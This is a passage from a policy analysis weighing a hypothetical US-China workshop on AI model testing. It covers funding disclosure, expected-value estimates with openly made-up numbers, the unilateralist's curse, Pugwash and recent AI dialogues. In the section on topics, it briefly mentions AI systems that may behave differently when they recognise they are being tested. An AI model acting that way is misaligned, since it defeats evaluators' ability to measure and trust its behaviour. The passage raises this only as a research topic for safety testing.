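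Proposals for international rules have the same weakness. In May 2026 OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, suggested a global AI body that could include China and resemble the International Atomic Energy Agency (The Star's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI governance body with US, China* (2026)). People are unlikely to take such a proposal seriously from a group that won't meet the body's potential Chinese members. Even the Bitcoin Policy Institute accepts that the US and China may one day have to negotiate on AI safety.

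Refusing contact with China does not guarantee safety from attack either. The Bitcoin Policy Institute criticised AI Now without alleging that it had any Chinese contacts. A group can give up the benefits of talking to China and still be named in a report about foreign influence because it opposes a data centre that a Chinese newspaper also opposes.

### Which precautions have evidence behind them

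Publishing the source of funds does not prevent an attack. The Wyss Foundation, founded by a Swiss billionaire, disclosed a 2024 grant of $1,255,000 to the educational arm of Americans for Financial Reform. Americans for Financial Reform signed the call for a halt to data centres the following year, and the Bitcoin Policy Institute used the disclosure to link the foundation to that call.

Disclosing a funder can reduce trust even in good work. In a 2012 experiment, Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues showed 269 American doctors summaries of invented drug trials. The doctors had less confidence in a trial when the summary named a drug company as the funder, however well designed the trial was. Readers of a workshop report might react similarly to funding from a Chinese university.

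Hiding the source of funding would usually be worse than disclosing it. The Bitcoin Policy Institute quotes The New York Times's finding that groups in Singham's network had interviewed each other's representatives "without disclosing their ties". The secrecy is more damaging than the interviews because it suggests the groups knew the ties would look bad. Disclosure also lets an honest group show quickly that an accusation is false. The workshop organisers should therefore publish who paid for what, and expect critics to use that information.

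There is less evidence on published agendas. Fox News knew about the Sanders panel in advance and attacked it before it began, while Concordia's private visit attracted little criticism. These cases are weak evidence for keeping quiet, because Sanders is a much bigger target than a technical briefing. Secrecy also lets critics imagine any agenda they like. A sensible but apparently untested compromise for the workshop would be to inform funders and employers beforehand, then publish the agenda and a short summary on the day it ends. Critics would have less time to press guests to withdraw and could not easily say that the organisers had hidden the meeting.

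Better evidence supports finding an unexpected defender. In *Rumors and Health Care Reform* (2017), the political scientist Adam Berinsky tested ways to correct false rumours about the 2010 US health law, including the claim that it set up "death panels" to decide who received care. A correction worked best when it came from a Republican politician, who had no obvious reason to defend a Democratic law. He also found that repeating a rumour could make it more believable, so organisers who reply to an accusation should describe what they did without quoting the accusation at length.

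Something similar happened in the argument over data centres, when Ryan Fedasiuk, a fellow at AEI who thinks the US badly needs more of them, wrote that "pretending AI anxiety is fake" was the surest path to failure. His warning is harder for Republicans to dismiss than the same point from a left-leaning think tank. The workshop organisers could ask a respected critic of Beijing to review their agenda or attend. If the critic refused, the organisers would at least learn early what the objection was likely to be.

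## Weighing a project when government reactions are uncertain

The organisers of the hypothetical workshop on testing AI models now have a modest agenda, a lawyer's advice and some idea of who might attack them, but they still have to decide whether to go ahead. They can use rough numbers to see which of their guesses matter most, but not to settle the decision.

### A worked example

The numbers here are made up. Suppose the workshop has a 10 percent chance of producing a benefit worth 50 points, such as a testing method that developers in both countries adopt. It also has a 10 percent chance of causing a backlash, such as a congressional investigation. In that case the organisers would lose funding and time, a harm of 20 points. Other people who work on AI with China would suffer another 20 points of harm, because their hosts and funders would become more cautious.

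Expected value = 0.10 × 50 − 0.10 × (20 + 20) = 5 − 4 = +1

If the chance of a backlash is 15 percent, the expected value is 5 − 6, or −1. The project breaks even at 12.5 percent, where the expected harm equals the expected benefit of 5.

Nobody can tell a 10 percent risk of backlash from a 15 percent risk on the evidence available. Suppose someone found records of 20 comparable workshops, two of which had led to a backlash. Exactly two backlashes would occur about 29 percent of the time if the true rate were 10 percent, and about 23 percent of the time if it were 15 percent. Someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely should now be only about 55 percent confident in the lower one. Telling them apart reliably would take roughly 300 workshops held under similar political conditions, and conditions in Washington and Beijing change much too quickly for that.

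The other inputs are just as uncertain. The expected value would fall to zero if the chance of a benefit were 8 percent instead of 10, or if staff time and travel, which the example leaves out, subtracted one point. If the chance of a benefit could be anywhere from 5 to 15 percent and the chance of a backlash from 5 to 20 percent, the expected value could be anywhere from −5.5 to +5.5. Despite the estimate of +1, the organisers should conclude that they don't know whether the expected value is positive.

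Changing the project would probably help more than refining the estimate of how likely a backlash is. If better planning cut the total harm of a backlash from 40 points to 25, the break-even chance would rise from 12.5 to 20 percent. It would then matter much less whether the true chance was 10 or 15 percent.

The answer also depends on whose losses the organisers count. If they ignore the cost to others, the workshop seems to be worth +3 at a 10 percent chance of backlash and +2 at 15 percent, and they would go ahead at any chance below 25 percent. Between 12.5 and 25 percent, the workshop would look good to them but do harm overall.

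Organisers can also make the opposite mistake and cancel a worthwhile project, because most of the benefit also goes to others. A university administrator might share the blame for a backlash but get little credit for a better test. If only 10 of the 50 points went to the organisers' own institution, it would expect to gain 1 point and lose 2, so it would cancel a workshop with an expected value of +1 for everyone combined.

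### When several groups can each act alone

A group that decides to go ahead should ask why others haven't. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) examines cases where any one of several well-meaning groups can start a project that affects them all. Each group estimates the project's value with some error. The project happens if even one group approves it, so the most optimistic group in effect decides for everyone, and that group is also the most likely to have overestimated the value.

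Suppose five think tanks are each considering a joint exercise on cyberattack techniques that would do more harm than good. None is selfish or reckless, but each has an independent 20 percent chance of wrongly approving it. The chance that all five decline is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 67 percent. With ten think tanks, it would be about 89 percent.

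Real think tanks talk to each other and read the same newspapers, so their errors are not independent. If all five always made the same mistake, the chance would fall back to 20 percent. The true figure is probably in between.

One of the paper's examples is Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who realised in 1939 that splitting uranium could set off an enormous explosion. He vowed to tell nobody, but when war broke out he feared that Germany was working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues. According to the paper, this triggered the British bomb project. He later decided he had overestimated the German threat, left the Manhattan Project, and went on to help run the Pugwash Conferences.

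Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the groups share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts, although sharing information is sometimes dangerous and people may still disagree afterwards. They also suggest that a group that can't consult the others discount its own estimate by asking whether the project would still seem worthwhile if every other group had considered it and declined. In one version of their model, a group that is the only one able to act should go ahead if its estimate is above zero, but if four groups could act, each should go ahead only if its estimate is at least one standard deviation above zero.

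The groups can also hold a vote and accept the result even if they disagree with it, which the paper sums up as "comply in action, defy in thought". If the five think tanks voted on the harmful exercise, at least three would have to be wrong for it to go ahead. The chance of it going ahead would be about 6 percent, compared with 67 percent when each can act alone.

Consultation can go wrong in the other direction if everyone gets a veto. Suppose the exercise is a good one, and each of the five has a 20 percent chance of wrongly objecting. If one objection can stop it, the chance that they block it is again 67 percent. Bostrom and colleagues call this "spoiling" and give UN Security Council vetoes as an example. A majority vote would wrongly block the exercise only about 6 percent of the time.

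The Chinese host of a joint project already needs several approvals, and an American funder, employer or lawyer can also stop the project. The organisers should therefore ask several informed people for advice without promising any of them a veto. A specific objection that the organisers can check, such as a legal bar, should count for more than a general feeling that the timing is wrong.

Some people think the worry about acting alone is exaggerated. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support a rule of deferring to the group. Daniel Ellsberg probably would not have leaked the Pentagon Papers, the secret US history of the Vietnam War, if he had first imagined a vote among everyone with access to them. An online essay, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, goes further and argues that loyalty, conformity and the punishment of dissenters already hold people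 back, so opponents of a project should have to name a specific harm.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the theory but thinks institutions often deal with the problem. A chemist can send a promising malaria drug on for further testing despite signs of side effects, because later trials exist to catch them. Armstrong worries most about rare disasters, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, and he puts future AI in all three categories.

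Under his distinction, a workshop session on published testing methods is like the malaria drug, since lawyers, hosts and the chair can all still stop it. Nobody can take back an unpublished attack technique after a speaker has described it, so one well-informed objection should usually be enough to remove it from the agenda.

### What Cold War dialogues achieved

The made-up 10 percent chance of a benefit is based on the assumption that unofficial meetings sometimes help. The best-known precedent is Pugwash, which began in July 1957 when 22 scientists from ten countries met in Canada to discuss nuclear weapons.

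British Pugwash (2025), a national branch of the Pugwash movement, links the movement's meetings to the 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests and the 1972 treaty that limited defences against ballistic missiles. In a 1972 draft report to the Soviet Academy of Sciences, Mikhail Millionshchikov, a senior Soviet physicist, credited Pugwash proposals with six agreements. But both accounts come from participants, and a report to the academy was unlikely to call the meetings a waste of time.

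Historians have been more careful about the influence of Pugwash. Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018), in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*, say it is difficult to assess because the talks were informal and many records are still classified. Several existing histories are also by or about people close to the movement. Kraft and her co-editors think Pugwash arguably changed the climate of opinion in which governments made policy, and may have influenced policy directly.

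The strongest evidence concerns missile defence. American scientists argued that missile defences would speed up the arms race, because each side would build more missiles to overwhelm them. At a 1964 conference in India, Millionshchikov defended the Soviet case for missile defences. He later recorded that he had privately changed his mind at a Pugwash meeting that year, and in 1969 he publicly opposed them. Official arms talks opened a month later and led to the 1972 treaty.

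It is therefore fairly clear that the contacts helped change an influential scientist's mind, but much less clear that he changed the minds of Soviet leaders. Little evidence survives of scientists making the argument to them directly, and the leaders may already have doubted that missile defences would work. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista has made the most detailed case that the scientists mattered. But American officials made the same argument in the official talks, so Soviet leaders would have heard it anyway.

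Some of the praise came from people outside the movement. *History of Philanthropy Literature Review* (Karnofsky, 2019) summarises a literature review for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The review cites participants in the treaty negotiations who credited Pugwash, and reports that Mikhail Gorbachev told Rotblat that Pugwash scientists had been crucial in shaping his views on nuclear weapons. This is better evidence than self-praise, though Gorbachev may have been trying to be polite to a man who had worked for the cause for decades. Karnofsky found the case for influence fairly strong but noted that he had not seen a detailed causal study.

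The effects of a later project are easier to trace. In May 1986 Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, proposed that US and Soviet scientists jointly monitor the two countries' nuclear test sites with seismometers. The Soviet physicist Evgeny Velikhov got his government's approval over a weekend. American seismologists reached Kazakhstan with their equipment on 9 July, and in August the US House of Representatives voted for a conditional halt to all but the smallest nuclear tests.

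von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran (2026), in *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race*, say that the Soviet display of openness had a "dramatic impact" on the House. They are describing their own work, and other pressures on Congress included a mass movement for a nuclear freeze. The dates and the seismic stations are well documented, while the effect on votes is the participants' judgement. It then took another six years for a moratorium to become law.

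Conditions in Moscow were also unusually good. Gorbachev had already stopped Soviet tests in 1985, and Velikhov was one of his close advisers. *The paradox of state strength*, a 1995 article by Evangelista, finds that campaigners for disarmament had considerable influence on Soviet policy in the 1980s. After 1989 they were freer to promote their ideas but less effective. A closed political system can be hard to enter, but someone who reaches the right leader may achieve a lot. The same could be true of Chinese scientists who advise the government today, although none is known to be as close to Xi as Velikhov was to Gorbachev.

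### What recent AI dialogues have achieved

The evidence on AI dialogues is thinner, mainly because they are so new.

| Dialogue | Well documented | Claimed mainly by participants |
|---|---|---|
| Pugwash and missile defence | Millionshchikov changed his public position between 1964 and 1969 | The meetings helped to produce the 1972 treaty |
| Seismic monitoring | American equipment reached Kazakhstan a month before the House vote | The project swayed the House |
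| Brookings–Tsinghua | The two teams agreed on human control of nuclear launches before Biden and Xi did | The dialogue helps governments find common ground |
| US–China talks in Thailand | The experts met there in the same month as the official Geneva talks | Track 2 work put AI on the presidents' agenda in 2023 |

None of the AI cases has yet produced evidence as good as Millionshchikov's change of mind, where an identifiable person held one view before the meetings and another afterwards. The notes of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue might contain something similar, but they are private.

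Participants' more modest claims are easier to believe. In a conversation published by Brookings, R. David Edelman says that officials have no time for "100-hour dialogues" or 50-page studies of every issue, so they rely on outside experts to explore the options. That seems right, and it can be true even if no expert has changed a president's mind. The Track 1.5 dialogue that met in Beijing in August has run since 2023, according to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026). This shows that both sides find it worth attending, but not that it influences policy.

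Pugwash is also unrepresentative, since people study it because it may have worked. Most of the value of such meetings could come from a few large successes. Suppose one workshop in 100 produced a benefit of 500 points and the rest produced nothing. The average benefit would still be 5, as in the worked example, but 99 of the 100 organisers would have achieved nothing. A funder who supports many projects might accept those odds, but they are harder on a small think tank that can afford only one.

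### How design choices change the calculation

The organisers have much more control over the workshop's design than over how governments react to it. The table starts from the example's expected value of +1 and shows the effect of one hypothetical change at a time.

| Choice | Assumed effect | New expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the most sensitive session | Benefit falls from 50 to 45, chance of backlash from 10 to 7 percent | +1.7 |
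| Meet in a neutral country | Chance of a benefit rises from 10 to 11 percent, because fewer guests withdraw | +1.5 |
| Each side pays its own costs | A backlash costs the organisers 15 instead of 20 | +1.5 |
| Keep the whole meeting secret | Chance of backlash falls to 6 percent, but its total cost rises from 40 to 70 | +0.8 |
| Tell both governments in advance | Chance of backlash falls to 7 percent, but there is a 20 percent chance that an official stops the meeting | +1.8 |
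| Start with a small trial | The trial costs 0.3 and reveals whether the risk of backlash is high or low | +1.8 |

These differences are no more certain than the original +1. They are still useful because it is easier to judge whether a change would help than to estimate the value of the whole project.

**Topic.** Dropping a session usually loses some of the benefit, and would not be worthwhile if the session were the main reason the Chinese experts wanted to come. At a Brookings event in October, covered by China Daily, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested discussing how to test systems that may behave differently when they recognise they are being tested. Each side could learn from the other's published work on this. Christian Ruhl, writing for Founders Pledge, which advises philanthropists, recommends declaring some topics off limits in advance. He also suggests that organisers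 ask for evidence when someone makes a claim about what a system can do, and say in later briefings if none was offered. Otherwise, people in Washington could hear an unsupported boast about a Chinese model reported as fact.

Neutral host countries have interests of their own. Kraft and colleagues describe how Austria welcomed Pugwash in 1958 and 1959 partly because its government wanted the country to become a hub for nuclear diplomacy. That did the scientists no obvious harm, but the workshop organisers should find out what a host government hopes to gain. Pugwash also saved money by meeting just before or after large scientific conferences in the same place. The workshop could do the same, and Chinese guests might then need only one permission to travel.

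Uncontroversial funding can be hard to find. After Pugwash dropped Cyrus Eaton, its controversial first patron, it struggled to replace him. In 1963 its American group thought it needed $50,000 a year (about $410,000 in 2019 dollars), but in most years it had to manage on about half that, according to Karnofsky. Some scientists could not attend because nobody could pay their fares. If each side of the workshop pays its own way, the organisers should check that this does not exclude the junior researchers who run the tests.

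A secret meeting that leaks looks worse than an open one. Pugwash found a workable compromise by holding its discussions in private and publishing a statement of its main findings and recommendations. Western officials were suspicious at first, but over the 1960s and 1970s they increasingly saw Pugwash as a useful channel. The published statements may have helped, though so did better relations between the governments.

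**Advance notice.** Informing governments gives them a chance to object, but makes it harder for them to say later that the meeting undermined official talks. With the numbers in the table, giving notice is worthwhile unless the chance that officials would stop the meeting is above about 55 percent. The seismic project could not have happened without officials, and one of the Americans had connections in the Reagan administration that helped speed up permission to send the seismometers to the Soviet Union. The workshop organisers should tell officials what they plan to do without asking for approval they don't legally need, because an official who might never have objected to a notice may feel obliged to refuse a request.

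A small trial is most useful when the organisers are very unsure how people will react. Suppose the chance of a backlash is equally likely to be 2 percent or 18 percent. The workshop is worth +4.2 in the first case and −2.2 in the second, so going ahead without knowing is worth +1 on average. If a short online meeting revealed which case was true, the organisers could cancel in the second and expect +2.1, less the cost of the meeting. A real trial would give a much less certain answer. Kyle Chan suggests a similar first step for the two governments, sharing limited information about incidents.

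A small step is only safe if the organisers can undo it, for example by postponing a second meeting or ending a joint reading group. They cannot undo teaching a guest a technique, even in a short session.

### When to decline or stop

Organisers should decline a project in any form if its main benefit depends on someone revealing a dangerous technique, if a Chinese participant would face a risk at home that she hasn't agreed to take, or if they would go ahead only by ignoring the harm to others.

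Another good reason to decline is that someone else is already doing the work. 80,000 Hours advises people in this field to consult a strong network and to ask what would happen if they were not involved. Suppose an existing dialogue would probably produce most of the same results, so the workshop would add 20 points instead of 50. Its expected value would be 2 − 4, or −2. Sending two good researchers to the existing dialogue would be cheaper. But if another group were about to hold a careless version of the workshop, replacing it with a careful one could be worth more than 50 points.

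Once the organisers have agreed to go ahead, they can't reconsider after every hostile headline. They could agree in advance which events would prompt a fresh decision:

- Washington adds a participant's institution to the Entity List, or either government restricts material on the agenda. The organisers should hold back any unpublished material until a lawyer has checked it.
- Either country detains or charges someone for similar work. Every participant should have a new chance to withdraw without giving a reason.
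- A politician or newspaper names the workshop or one of its guests. The backlash is then no longer hypothetical, and the question is whether cancelling would reduce the damage or look like an admission.
- A partner asks for something new, such as access to an unreleased model, a different sponsor or a joint political statement. The organisers should treat this as a new project and assess it from the beginning.
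- A serious AI incident occurs. Better tests would then be more valuable, but participants might also be under pressure to disclose more than they should.
- The two governments publish a definition of a serious incident or hold their promised AI session. This is good news, but the workshop might now duplicate official work.

The organisers should ignore money they have already spent, since going ahead won't recover it, but they should count the losses that cancelling would cause. Suppose that a late cancellation would embarrass the Chinese host and lose 2 points of goodwill. If the chance of a backlash had risen to 15 percent, holding the workshop would be worth −1 and cancelling it −2, so the organisers should go ahead even though they would not have started at those odds. They should cancel only if the chance rose above 17.5 percent. The loss from cancelling late is a good reason to make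 the main decision early. For a workshop in the last week of March, late February would be sensible, after the trade truce has expired or been renewed and before anyone has bought a non-refundable plane ticket.

A different rule should apply to a series of meetings, because a year without a policy result is only weak evidence that the series is useless. Suppose a useful series has a 10 percent chance of producing a visible result in its first year and a useless one has a 2 percent chance. If nothing happens, an organiser who began at even odds should still give the series a 48 percent chance of being useful (0.9 / (0.9 + 0.98)).

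The organisers can learn more from what participants do next. They can check whether anyone ran the other side's tests on their own models, and whether the Chinese university sent engineers or only people from its international office. If two meetings pass and nobody has used anything from the first, the organisers should probably give the money to another project.
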